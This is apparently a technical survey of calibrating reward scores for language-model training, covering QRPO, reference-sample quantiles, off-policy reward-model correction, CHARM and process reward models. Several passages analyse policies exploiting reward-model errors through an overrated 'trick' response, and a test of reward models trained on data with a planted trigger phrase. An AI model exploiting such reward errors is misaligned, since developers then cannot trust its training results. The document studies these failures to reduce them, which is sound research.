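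Earlier methods cancel Z(x) by subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another. Direct preference optimization (DPO; Rafailov et al.) then requires only a label for which response is better, while REBEL fits the size of the reward gap. Both methods determine only the difference between two responses, so training can make both responses less likely as long as the gap between them widens, and the lost probability may go to unscored responses.

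With quantile scores and no ties, Z is β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt, and QRPO minimises

(q(x, y) − β · log Z − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)))².

At β = 0.1, β · log Z is about 0.77, so a response at the 90th percentile should become about 3.7 times as likely as under the reference policy, and one at the 50th percentile about one-fifteenth as likely. Only the top 23% of the reference policy's responses gain probability, and this share falls to 5% at β = 0.01 and 1% at β = 0.001.

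Matrenok and colleagues observed this threshold in training. In one preference dataset, the preferred responses had an average quantile score of about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45. At β = 0.1, the policy made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At β = 0.01 and below, it made both less likely, which QRPO was meant to avoid.

### QRPO on code

The clearest test used LeetCode programming problems. The reward was the share of test cases that a program passed, and the final evaluation used the same measure, so no model scored the programs. The policy started as Llama 8B Tülu 3 SFT, generated 20 solutions to each training problem, and was trained on their scores.

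| Method | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 18.8% |
| SimPO | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 26.1% |
| DPO | 30.2% |
| QRPO | 32.7% |

SimPO is a variant of DPO that corrects for length. Matrenok and colleagues argue that QRPO does better than both because they keep only which of two answers scored higher, so a pair passing 90% and 95% of tests is treated the same as a pair passing none and 95%. That can't be the whole explanation, because REBEL uses the size of the gap between scores and still did worse than DPO.

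QRPO leads DPO by 2.5 points. The reported errors, 1.0 and 1.4 points, come from sampling three times from the same trained models. They don't include variation between training runs, because the researchers didn't repeat the training. The researchers also set aside half the test problems for choosing settings, and having only about 110 left adds uncertainty. Pass rates can also tie, since programs often fail every test or pass them all, and the simple formula for Z is then only approximate.

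### QRPO on chat

For chat, Matrenok and colleagues trained two starting models on two datasets and compared their answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark of 805 questions. The table gives win rates adjusted for answer length.

| Starting model and dataset | Start | DPO | REBEL | SimPO | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 18.1% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 49.2% | 50.6% |
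| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 18.1% | 39.4% | 39.5% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 27.6% | 42.1% | 40.7% | 44.0% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 27.2% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% | 38.8% |

With the length adjustment, QRPO came first or tied for first each time, though its lead with Mistral was small. Without the adjustment, DPO and SimPO both beat it by about three points for Mistral on Magpie-Air. The researchers tuned carefully, giving each method 225 training runs across the experiments. They used ArmoRM, the reward model that had also supplied the training signal, to choose the best run on one set of prompts, then reported that run's results on another set.

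They also report that QRPO favours long answers less than DPO and SimPO do. REBEL shows the same improvement without using quantile scores, so the more likely cause is training on ArmoRM's scores directly instead of turning them into preferences. QRPO's answers still seem to have run long for Llama on UltraFeedback, where adjusting for length lowered its win rate from 65.6% to 49.8%.

### More reference samples and different training responses

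Matrenok and colleagues found that the effect of adding reference samples depended on the source of the training responses. When the reference policy had written them, performance rose steadily with more reference samples. One or three samples were enough for responses from Magpie-Air, which were written by a stronger model, because most of them fell in the sparse upper tail described earlier.

The better source of reference samples depended on β. At β = 0.1, the reference policy's own responses gave better results with relatively few samples. At β = 0.003, the stronger model's responses gave the best results overall, and the reference policy's own responses came close only with many samples. In early experiments, a lower sampling temperature made the reference scores less varied and the trained policy worse.

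These tests concern distribution shift in the policy's training data. ArmoRM was both the reward model and the judge, so the tests don't show whether its errors grew on the new policy's responses.

The best chat runs barely used the quantile scale, because they had only one reference sample per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one sample, every quantile score is 0 or 1. These runs used β = 0.0003, where a response scored 1 starts only 0.0024 below its target in the loss and a response scored 0 starts 0.998 above it. The first training steps would therefore push responses scored 0 down about 400 times as hard as they push responses scored 1 up. Matrenok and colleagues found that such runs improve quickly and can then deteriorate sharply, and they advise against very small β when a model must keep many different skills.

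They recommend training for several rounds at a larger β, using the latest policy as the reference policy for the next round. This also helps when nearly every response outscores the old reference samples, so that the quantile scores barely distinguish between responses. They prove that N rounds at β produce the same policy as one round at β / N, but the proof requires the same reward in every round, and new reference samples change the quantile scores. After two rounds at β = 0.1 with a fixed reward, the exact solution beats the original reference policy 95% of the time. If the developer recomputes the quantile scores after the first round, it wins about 99% of the time. Updating the reference policy therefore optimizes the reward more strongly than the same number of rounds with a fixed reward, which also increases the effect of the reward model's errors.

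### How much of the gain comes from calibration

Of these comparisons, only the one between PPO on quantile scores and PPO on raw scores changes the reward and little else, since both use the same reward model and starting policy. Quantile scores did better on both dialogue tasks, as judged by a model. The best-of-N gains are larger, but they come from combining the quantile score with a transformation, and the competing methods had no reward designed for best-of-N.

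QRPO differs from DPO in three ways: it uses reward values instead of preferences, learns from single responses instead of pairs, and uses quantile scores. REBEL is the closest comparison because it also uses reward values, but it still needs pairs and used a different β range. By contrast, the experiment with more reference samples isolates the precision of the quantile scores, and shows that greater precision helps when the training responses were generated by the reference policy.

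Later work doesn't always separate these factors either. In *DDO-RM*, Zhang and colleagues subtract the current policy's average score from each candidate response's score, turn the results into target probabilities, and train the policy to match them. On a small model with 410 million parameters, this method ranked 56.0% of preference pairs correctly, compared with 52.4% for DPO, averaged over three runs. The centring can't explain the improvement, because subtracting the same number from every candidate's score doesn't change the target probabilities. A cleaner test would train the same policy with the same algorithm on raw, centred, standardised and quantile scores, repeat each run several times, and have people judge the answers.

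## Errors that reference samples cannot repair

Reference-based corrections never reverse a reward model's ranking of responses to the same prompt. If the model scores the worse of two responses higher, the correction won't make the better one score higher. Best-of-N uses only this ranking, so it picks the same response before and after the correction, however overrated that response is.

### Where the argument can fail

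The argument assumes the developer compares all the responses to a prompt with the same reference samples. Suppose two responses have exact quantile scores of 0.80 and 0.75, and the developer draws ten new reference samples for each. The lower-scoring response then gets the higher estimate 29% of the time. These reversals come only from sampling noise, and they undo correct rankings as readily as incorrect ones.

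Even with shared samples, responses that outscore all K of them tie at 1.0, and best-of-N needs a rule for choosing between them. Using the raw scores to break ties leads to the same choice as using raw scores alone, while choosing at random can change the result, sometimes for the better. In the earlier example where 1% of responses used a trick to earn a score of 6, best-of-100 picked a trick response 63% of the time. With ten reference samples and random tie-breaking, this falls to about 23%, because several ordinary responses usually share the top score. But random tie-breaking also discards correct distinctions between tied responses, so it would make best-of-100 worse if the reward model were accurate.

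The argument covers one prompt and one reward model. A correction can still change which responses pass a filter over many prompts. When a developer adds up scores from several reward models, standardised and quantile scores can also change the ranking within a prompt. In KL-regularised training, the exact solution still gives the larger boost to whichever response the reward model scores higher.

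### The best of a bad set

The best of ten bad answers gets a top quantile score, which can spoil a filter even if the reward model makes no mistakes.

Suppose a developer has many reference-policy responses to each of 50 easy prompts and 50 hard ones. The policy is correct 90% of the time on the easy prompts and 2% of the time on the hard ones, and the reward model ranks every correct response above every wrong one. The developer keeps responses with a quantile score of at least 0.9, which are the top tenth for each prompt. All of the kept responses to easy prompts are correct, but only a fifth of those to hard prompts are, so 40% of the filtered data is wrong. Yet 46% of the original pool was correct, more than enough to fill the filtered set.

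Comparing responses with an answer of known quality avoids this problem. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used the score of a stock refusal as the reference value. A response can score higher than ten harmful responses and still be harmful, but if it scores higher than the refusal, it has met a fixed standard, at least as measured by the reward model.

### When the policy outgrows its samples

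As a policy improves, more of its responses outscore every reference sample and get the same score of 1.0. The figures in the table hold if both policies' raw scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Policy's lead in mean score | Win rate over reference policy | Responses scoring 1.0, K = 10 | Responses scoring 1.0, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 76% | 32% | 8% |
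| 2 | 92% | 66% | 32% |
| 3 | 98% | 90% | 68% |

Responses that score 1.0 all get the same reward, even if some are better than others. Only the KL penalty distinguishes them, and it favours those that the reference policy was more likely to write. The remaining signal comes from responses that score lower than at least one reference sample, so training mostly teaches the policy to avoid its worst responses. Drawing new reference samples from the latest policy, as in QRPO's later rounds, restores the signal.

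The ceiling also has a benefit, since it limits what a policy can gain from an extreme error. In the example with the trick, training on raw scores with β = 1 produced trick responses 69% of the time. With quantile scores and β = 0.1, the exact solution produces them 9.5% of the time. Part of the difference is that the second policy stays closer to the reference policy. At the same KL divergence as the first, about 2.7, it would produce trick responses 34% of the time.

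Quantile scores protect more against larger errors. If the trick earned a raw score of 60, training on raw scores would produce almost nothing but trick responses, but the quantile scores wouldn't change. The ceiling on quantile scores reduces the damage from a wrong ranking but doesn't correct the ranking. A policy that writes trick responses 34% of the time still writes them 34 times as often as the reference policy does.

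### Reference samples that the reward model misjudges

The reference samples can themselves be unlike anything in the reward model's training data, which makes their scores a poor baseline. Suppose a reward model scores bulleted lists 3 points too high. The reference policy always writes lists, and their average true quality is 1, so their average score is 4. A new response in plain prose has a true quality of 2 and a score of 2. Its centred score is 2 − 4 = −2, although it is 1 point better than the average reference response.

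If the new response were also a list, the 3 extra points would cancel. Reference samples remove an error only when the reward model makes the same error on the samples and on the response. As with centred rewards, a shared error becomes less likely as the policy in training moves away from the reference policy. It is also doubtful when the samples come from an unrelated model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's samples, for example, were much longer than the responses they scored, so any bias towards length would have distorted the comparison.

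### Errors that scores alone cannot reveal

More scores, even from several judges, can't separate a response's true quality from an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab write each judge's score as the response's true quality plus an error. If we add any quantity that varies between responses, such as a bonus for length, to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether longer answers are better or every judge overrates them. Reference samples don't help, because they only provide more scores of the same kind.

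Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose each judge's error has a shared part with variance C and an independent part with variance U. For J judges, the variance of the average score's error is C + U / J, but the expected disagreement is (J − 1) / J · U, which doesn't depend on C.

| Ten judges | Error variance of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors (C = 0.9, U = 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.09 |
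| Mostly independent errors (C = 0.1, U = 0.9) | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The panel that disagrees nine times as much is by far the more accurate one.

Finding shared errors requires outside evidence of quality, such as human ratings or an exact check of an answer. A single stronger judge is an imperfect substitute, because its own mistakes look like errors shared by all the judges measured against it. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can solve this problem if their errors are independent. The developer computes the judges' errors against each measure, then takes the covariance between the two sets of results, which cancels the measures' own noise. Afrin and Shihab recommend two different kinds of measure, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, because two similar language models may make the same mistakes.

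### The planted-phrase test

One experiment seems to contradict the order-preservation argument. Balashankar and colleagues trained reward models on data in which every preferred response began with an added phrase, "Sure" for helpfulness and "Sorry, I can't help you with that" for harmlessness. They then tested the models on pairs in which the worse response had the phrase instead. A model that had learned to reward the phrase would get many of these pairs wrong. They report that "calibrated" reward models kept more of their accuracy than uncalibrated ones.

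Converting a fixed reward model's scores to quantiles can produce this result only through ties. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the conversion either preserves their order or makes them tie. Ties can raise measured accuracy if the reward model is usually wrong. Suppose it ranks only 30% of the reversed pairs correctly, and a fifth of both the correct and the incorrect pairs become ties. Counting each tie as half correct gives an accuracy of 34%, even though the reward model is unchanged.

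Balashankar and colleagues don't explain how they built the calibrated reward models for this test. For their main experiments, they write that they trained both uncalibrated and calibrated reward models on the preference data, which suggests two separate networks. But they also write that they calibrated on the reinforcement-learning training data, which suggests a single network with converted scores. A second network could rank responses differently, but the gain would then come from its training procedure, which they don't describe. If there was only one network, only ties could explain the gain.

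The test does not show in either case that quantile scores make an existing reward model less dependent on a planted phrase. Balashankar and colleagues use the test to help explain why InfAlign-CTRL improved win rates. A simpler explanation is that quantile scores limit what a policy can gain from an extreme score, which requires no change in ranking. Converting the poisoned reward model's own scores to quantiles and counting ties separately would settle the question, since every untied pair should keep its order.

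### Retraining on reweighted pairs

Changing the ranking requires a different reward model, and training one requires information that the scores don't contain. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take it from the original preference labels. They retrain the reward model on the same pairs, but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The loss for each pair becomes

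w · (−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))),

where w = [π(y_w | x) / π_SFT(y_w | x)] · [π(y_l | x) / π_SFT(y_l | x)].

Here π is the current policy, and π_SFT is the supervised fine-tuned policy that generated the training responses. If π is twice as likely as π_SFT to generate each of the two responses, the pair's weight is 2 × 2 = 4. The weights don't include the probability of the label, because people's preference between two responses doesn't depend on which policy generated them. The weighted loss averaged over pairs from π_SFT equals the unweighted loss averaged over pairs from π, as long as π_SFT could have generated every response that π can.

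Without the weights, the estimate is inconsistent, meaning it doesn't approach the right answer even with unlimited data. More data brings the reward model closer to the best fit for the old policy's responses, but training requires the best fit for the current policy's responses. These fits differ when the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a curve, the best line sloped upwards for short answers and downwards for long ones. More short answers would only have made the estimate of the upward slope more precise.

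The weights can make the estimate depend on very few labels. Suppose the old policy writes short answers 95% of the time and long ones 5% of the time, and the current policy does the reverse. Of 10,000 training pairs, about 25 contain two long answers. Each gets a weight of 19² = 361, and together they account for 90% of the total weight.

With responses of a hundred tokens, the weights vary far more than this. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise them to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments, which makes them nearly equal. A pair that the current policy is 10⁴³ times less likely to write still keeps about 91% of its weight. The small exponent makes training stable but removes most of the correction required by the theory.

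They trained each policy in rounds of 100,000 samples and retrained the reward model between rounds. They also changed the KL penalty at each round to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, instead of people, labelled the training pairs and judged the final responses. The table gives win rates against the datasets' reference responses.

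| Task and policy | DPO | PPO | Corrected, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% (GRPO) | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The corrected method came first in every row, though by only a few points on chat. The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 1.7 points for the corrected method and 2.7 for PPO. The other rows use one run each. With GPT-4.1 nano as labeller and judge, the method also beat PPO on summaries, 70.4% to 57.0%. Retraining the reward model twice added 19% to the total training time.

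Most of the gain may come from the change to the KL penalty. In a separate set of single runs, PPO reached 59.6%, and the corrected method reached 68.6% after two rounds. PPO with the new KL penalty and the original reward model reached 67.5%, which leaves 1.1 points for the retrained reward model. The corrected method reached 71.7% after three rounds. Ackermann and colleagues don't say how many times the comparison run moved its KL reference, so it is unclear what caused that further gain.

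Even the part of the improvement due to retraining may not come from the weights. Reward models trained separately on the same data make somewhat different errors, so the errors a policy has learned to exploit in one may be absent from the next. Retraining the reward model without weights would show how much the weights add, but Ackermann and colleagues do not report such a run. Varying the power from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates of 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend, compared with 64.4% for PPO.

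The best evidence for the weights comes from a small two-dimensional example in which the researchers used them at full strength. The reward model was a network with only four hidden units, too small to fit the true reward everywhere. Ordinary PPO improved the policy at first and then made it worse, while reweighting brought the policy close to the best possible one in three rounds.

The method also needs the probability the original policy gave each training response. A developer who generated the responses can compute it, but someone using a public dataset usually can't, because those responses come from several models, some of which are available only through a company's service.

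### Correcting a bias towards particular models

Outside ratings can help when the training probabilities are unknown. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, and the difference between two models' ratings implies how often one should beat the other:

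P = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of other model − rating of model) / 400)).

A model rated 100 points below another should win 36% of the time. Zhu and colleagues compared the ratings with the scores that five reward models gave to answers on 805 prompts. Models with higher ratings generally got higher scores, but Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained with preference optimisation, sometimes scored above much stronger models. Many other small models trained this way also ranked unusually high.

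The mismatch degree, |P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P), measures this bias, where P is the win rate implied by the ratings and P̂ is the win rate predicted from the reward model's score gaps. If the ratings imply 36% and the reward model predicts 80%, the mismatch degree is 0.44 / 0.64 = 0.69. Between Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO and GPT-4o-mini, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 across the five reward models. The highest value belonged to the Skywork reward model that Ackermann and colleagues used as their judge, so their win rates may not match people's preferences.

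To correct a reward model, Zhu and colleagues take 20,000 prompts and collect one answer to each from the overrated model and one from a comparison model. They find a single number to add to all the overrated model's scores so that the predicted win rate matches the ratings. If that number is −3, an answer from that model that had won 5 to 3 now loses 2 to 3, while one that had won 9 to 3 still wins 6 to 3. Finally, they continue training the reward model on the new winners and losers.

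This correction applies to only one of a prompt's two answers, so unlike a prompt's offset, it changes their order. Because of the further training, the corrected reward model also doesn't need the identity of the model that wrote a response. As a control, the researchers trained each reward model on the same pairs with its original preferences. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses that may differ only subtly or in style.

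| Reward model | Mismatch degree | Original | Own labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| GRM | 0.508 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

Corrected labels raised accuracy by an average of 0.74 points over the original reward models and 0.64 over the controls. So further training alone explains little of the gain, which is itself small. Accuracy rose most on Skywork's chat questions, from 68.7% to 73.9%. But three of the five reward models got worse on the benchmark's hard comparisons, by 1.2 to 2.3 points.

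The researchers also used Skywork to label pairs for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO. They tested the policy on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows explicit instructions. Under strict scoring, the policy satisfied every instruction in 56.8% of prompts before training, 56.2% after training on the original reward model's labels, and 57.7% after training on the corrected model's labels.

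The ratings determine only the overall win rate, so nobody knows whether each changed label is right. The single offset reverses the pairs that the overrated model won most narrowly, and in some of those pairs its answer may have been better. Using a separate offset for each of six kinds of prompt raised Skywork's accuracy to 72.3%, compared with 71.4% for a single offset in the same experiment. The mismatch degree ranged from 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 for factual questions, so a single offset did not suit every kind of prompt.

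The new labels can also reverse a bias. Preferred answers contained emojis 2.4 times as often as rejected ones under the original labels, but only 0.6 times as often after the correction. Emojis have little to do with quality, so a reward model trained on the new labels may learn to penalise a style that the overrated model happens to use.

The mismatch degree can also mislead when the spread of scores is wrong. Suppose the ratings imply a 75% win rate, and the reward model ranks the stronger model's answer first on 75% of prompts, but with very small score gaps. The predicted win rate is then about 50% and the mismatch degree is 0.33. The method would add an offset to correct this, although the reward model's rankings already matched the 75% win rate.

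A policy still in training has no Arena rating, so a developer can't use this method to measure how much the reward model overrates it. The correction may still help if the policy picks up habits that rated models share. For new habits, the developer needs fresh labels on the policy's own responses.

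## Calibrating scores to a particular model's success rate

In mathematics, researchers can label a policy's own responses by checking them against an answer key, without human judgement. They have used such labels to calibrate process reward models, which take a problem and the steps written so far, called a prefix, and output a score between 0 and 1. Developers use these scores to abandon unpromising attempts early or to choose among finished solutions. They often interpret the score as the probability that the attempt will end in a correct answer.

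### Why one score can't suit every policy

A finished answer is right or wrong whoever wrote it, but the chances of a half-finished one depend on who finishes it. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, therefore define success probability for a particular language model:

p = Pr(this model reaches a correct answer | problem, steps so far).

Suppose a strong model completes a half-finished proof correctly 80% of the time and a weak model 20% of the time. A score of 0.8 is right for the strong model but too high by 0.6 for the weak one, and a score of 0.5 is off by 0.3 for both. More training data can't fix this, because the process reward model's input doesn't include which model will finish the proof. The style of a prefix may hint at its writer, but before the first step the input is only the problem, so every policy gets the same score.

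Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts:

score − p₂ = (score − p₁) + (p₁ − p₂).

Here p₁ is the success probability of the policy whose attempts supplied the training labels, and p₂ is that of the policy now in use. With a score of 0.85, p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.2, the total error is 0.65. Only 0.05 of this is error in estimating the original policy's success probability, and the other 0.6 comes from the change of policy.

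They measured both parts on mathematics problems with images. With the original policy, errors were centred on zero for familiar kinds of problem and were larger for an unfamiliar set of geometry problems. When a smaller model continued the prefixes, scores were too high on average even on familiar problems, and more so on unfamiliar ones. By the same formula, scores would tend to be too low for a policy stronger than the original.

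### How Park and colleagues calibrate

Park and colleagues adapt an existing process reward model to one policy at a time:

1. Take 500 problems from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and sample eight solutions to each from the policy.
2. Cut each solution after every step, and have the policy continue each prefix eight times.
3. Check the final answers. The share of correct endings becomes the target for that prefix, so five correct endings out of eight give a target of 0.625.
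4. Fine-tune the process reward model to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the target from the problem and the prefix.

The second step takes a lot of compute. If each solution has 20 steps, it requires 1,280 continuations per problem and 640,000 in total, and each new policy requires a new set. The fine-tuning takes far less compute because it changes only the output layer and a small set of added weights. Developers can still get the original score from the same network.

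These quantiles are different from the quantile scores described earlier, which rank a response among reference responses. A predicted 10% quantile of 0.3 means that, among prefixes with similar features, about one in ten has a success rate below 0.3. The technique for learning such predictions is called quantile regression. For a level β, a prediction r and a target t, the loss is

β · max(0, t − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − t).

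With β = 0.1, a prediction that is 0.2 too high has a loss of 0.18, while one that is 0.2 too low has a loss of 0.02. Raising the prediction slightly increases the loss at a rate of 0.9 for each target below it and reduces it at a rate of 0.1 for each target above it. The two effects balance when a tenth of the targets lie below the prediction.

Eight continuations give a noisy target. If a prefix's true success probability is 0.05, all eight fail 66% of the time, making the target zero. Noise also biases low quantiles downward. If every prefix in a group has a true success probability of 0.5, the targets still vary, and their 10% quantile is 0.25. More continuations would reduce this error but require more compute.

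Reference-based calibration also starts with samples from a chosen policy but doesn't check whether they are correct, so it can give a high score to the best of several bad samples. Park and colleagues' method should instead give every prefix a score near 0 on a problem that the policy always gets wrong. It can also change which of two prefixes scores higher, because it learns from the prefixes' text as well as their original scores. But it needs checkable answers, which rules out most open-ended chat.

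### Calibration errors for six policies

Park and colleagues tested the method on six small policies, mainly using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open process reward model that they call Qwen-PRM. They used MATH500, which has 500 test problems similar to the calibration problems, and 60 harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table gives Brier scores (mean squared errors, lower is better) for the predicted median after calibration. The last column shows the worst Brier score possible on AIME from always predicting the policy's average success rate there.

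| Policy | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after | AIME, constant (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.194 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.205 | 0.121 | 0.227 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.154 | 0.127 | 0.330 | 0.073 | 0.085 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.289 | 0.072 | 0.081 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.161 | 0.089 | 0.385 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
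| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148 | 0.083 | 0.414 | 0.069 | 0.121 |

Calibration lowered the error in every case. Before calibration, most of the error came from overestimates, which accounted for 97% of R1-Qwen-7B's Brier score on AIME and 71% on MATH500.

Success on AIME is so rare that simply predicting low numbers would achieve most of the improvement there, even though the AIME results look the most impressive. R1-Qwen-7B solves an AIME problem in 14.1% of single attempts. If m is the average success rate, always predicting m gives a Brier score equal to the variance of the success rates. That variance is at most m(1 − m), which it reaches only if every prefix is certain to succeed or fail. For R1-Qwen-7B the limit is 0.141 × 0.859 = 0.121, treating the average over prefixes as equal to the single-attempt success rate, which should be roughly true. A constant prediction would therefore achieve at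 least about 85% of the fall in Brier score from 0.414 to 0.069.

For Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Llama-8B, even the upper limit on the constant's Brier score is better than the calibrated scores' result. For Llama-3.1-8B, always predicting zero would also beat the calibrated scores, with a Brier score of at most 0.027. For the other four policies, the calibrated scores' Brier score is below the constant's upper limit, but the constant's actual Brier score could be even lower. The AIME figures are therefore weak evidence that the calibrated scores can distinguish promising attempts from hopeless ones.

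Park and colleagues calibrated only on MATH problems, where R1-Qwen-7B succeeds about three-quarters of the time, but the corrected scores still fell to roughly the right level on the harder AIME problems. This is one advantage over the constant, which requires AIME's success rate, and a developer can't know that rate without AIME answers.

### Why simpler corrections fail on AIME

Park and colleagues compared their method with three standard corrections fitted to the same kind of data. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by one constant before turning them into probabilities. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Histogram binning sorts scores into equal-width ranges and replaces each score with the observed success rate in its range. All three worked fairly well when a policy's scores were too high nearly everywhere, as for Llama-3.2-1B, but they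 did poorly on AIME.

Each of these corrections depends only on the score. Suppose prefixes with a score of 0.9 succeed 75% of the time on MATH and 15% of the time on AIME. A correction fitted to MATH turns 0.9 into about 0.75 on both, which is 0.6 too high on AIME. Fine-tuning avoids this because the network also takes the problem's text as input and can learn that certain kinds of problems are hard for this policy. The fine-tuned scores also had lower errors than the three corrections in tests with two other process reward models, Shepherd and ReasonEval.

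### Choosing how many solutions to sample

Calibration matters little if a developer only wants to rank solutions, but it matters a great deal for deciding how many to sample. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. To have at least one correct attempt with probability C, a developer needs (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 1 − C, which gives

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

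With C = 0.99, the rule gives 7 attempts when p = 0.5 and 90 when p = 0.05. If the score overestimates p, the rule can give too few attempts. For example, if the score is 0.9 but the true probability is 0.05, the rule gives only 2 attempts, which have a 10% chance of including a correct answer.

Park and colleagues use the 10% quantile for p, so that the estimate is usually too low, and cap N at 64. They prove that, without the cap, at least one attempt is correct with probability at least C · (1 − b), where b is the chance that the estimate is too high. With C = 0.99 and b = 0.1, the bound is 89%. The proof assumes that new problems come from the same source as the calibration problems, but AIME problems don't. A correct attempt also helps only if the process reward model picks it.

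The table compares fixed best-of-64 with the adaptive rule. Both use the original Qwen-PRM scores to choose the final answer, so calibration affects only the number of samples.

| Policy | MATH500, best-of-64 | MATH500, adaptive | Samples used | AIME, best-of-64 | AIME, adaptive | Samples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.6% | 46.2% | 64% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 62.2% | 36% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 97% |
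| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 76.6% | 75.4% | 25% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.4% | 83.7% | 23% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 91% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 34% | 18.3% | 12.2% | 97% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 86.4% | 85.7% | 31% | 26.7% | 18.0% | 96% |

On MATH500, the rule used 36% to 77% fewer samples and lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points. Without calibration, Qwen-PRM gave nearly every problem a score close to 1, so the rule drew an average of only 1.04 samples per problem for each of the six policies. Llama-3.2-1B then solved 22.8% of the problems, no better than with a single attempt.

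These savings don't show how much adapting the number of samples to each problem contributes. The rule drew an average of about 20 samples per problem for R1-Qwen-7B, and best-of-20 on every problem would have used about as many samples and might have lost just as little accuracy. The rule did give harder problems more samples, drawing about four times as many for the hardest level of MATH500 problems as for the easiest.

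On AIME the rule saved almost no samples, which is reasonable for problems this hard. R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy fell from 26.7% to 18.0%, about 5 problems out of 60, which is stranger because the rule still used 96% of the samples. To cause that drop, the roughly 140 samples it withheld, out of 3,840, would have had to come from exactly the problems where they decided the outcome. Chance seems a likelier explanation. The best-of-64 figures appear to come from a single run, while the adaptive figures average 100 trials. Qwen-2.5-7B also gained 7 points while using fewer samples. For Llama-3.2-1B, the rule drew all 64 samples on every problem, which makes it identical to best-of-64, yet the results differ by one problem.

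Park and colleagues also applied the rule to beam search, which uses the scores of partial solutions. Beam search keeps several prefixes, extends each in several ways, and keeps only the highest-scoring results. One adaptive version tries fewer extensions when the remaining prefixes look likely to succeed. On MATH500, R1-Llama-8B's accuracy rose from 70.2% with full beam search to 85.4% with this version, which generated 40% as much text. A smaller search is less likely to select an overrated prefix, so less over-optimisation may explain part of the improvement. But the researchers had the resources to run each search only once, and they scored prefixes only at every fifth step.

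### Good calibration with bad rankings

A process reward model can be fairly well calibrated and still be bad at selecting solutions. In tests by Park and colleagues, ReasonEval had relatively low calibration errors from the start. But using it to pick the best of 64 solutions from R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500 reduced accuracy to 62.8%, from 75.6% for a single attempt. Using Qwen-PRM, which was badly calibrated, raised accuracy to 86.4%.

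The adaptive rule made ReasonEval less harmful, reaching 70.2% accuracy with 17% of the samples, because it gave the scorer fewer solutions to choose from. Using a calibrated score to set the number of samples can't make up for a bad ranking when the original score still picks the answer.

### Learning the whole distribution with optimal transport

Quantile regression learns only the quantile levels chosen before training, and it learns each one separately, so the predicted 50% quantile can fall below the 10% quantile. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both problems with optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another while moving its values as little as possible.

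For single numbers, keeping the values in order turns one distribution into another with the least total movement. For example, to turn 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 into 0, 0.25 and 0.5, the map sends 0.7 to 0, 0.8 to 0.25 and 0.9 to 0.5. If the starting values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the map is the target's quantile function, so an input of 0.1 returns the target's 10% quantile.

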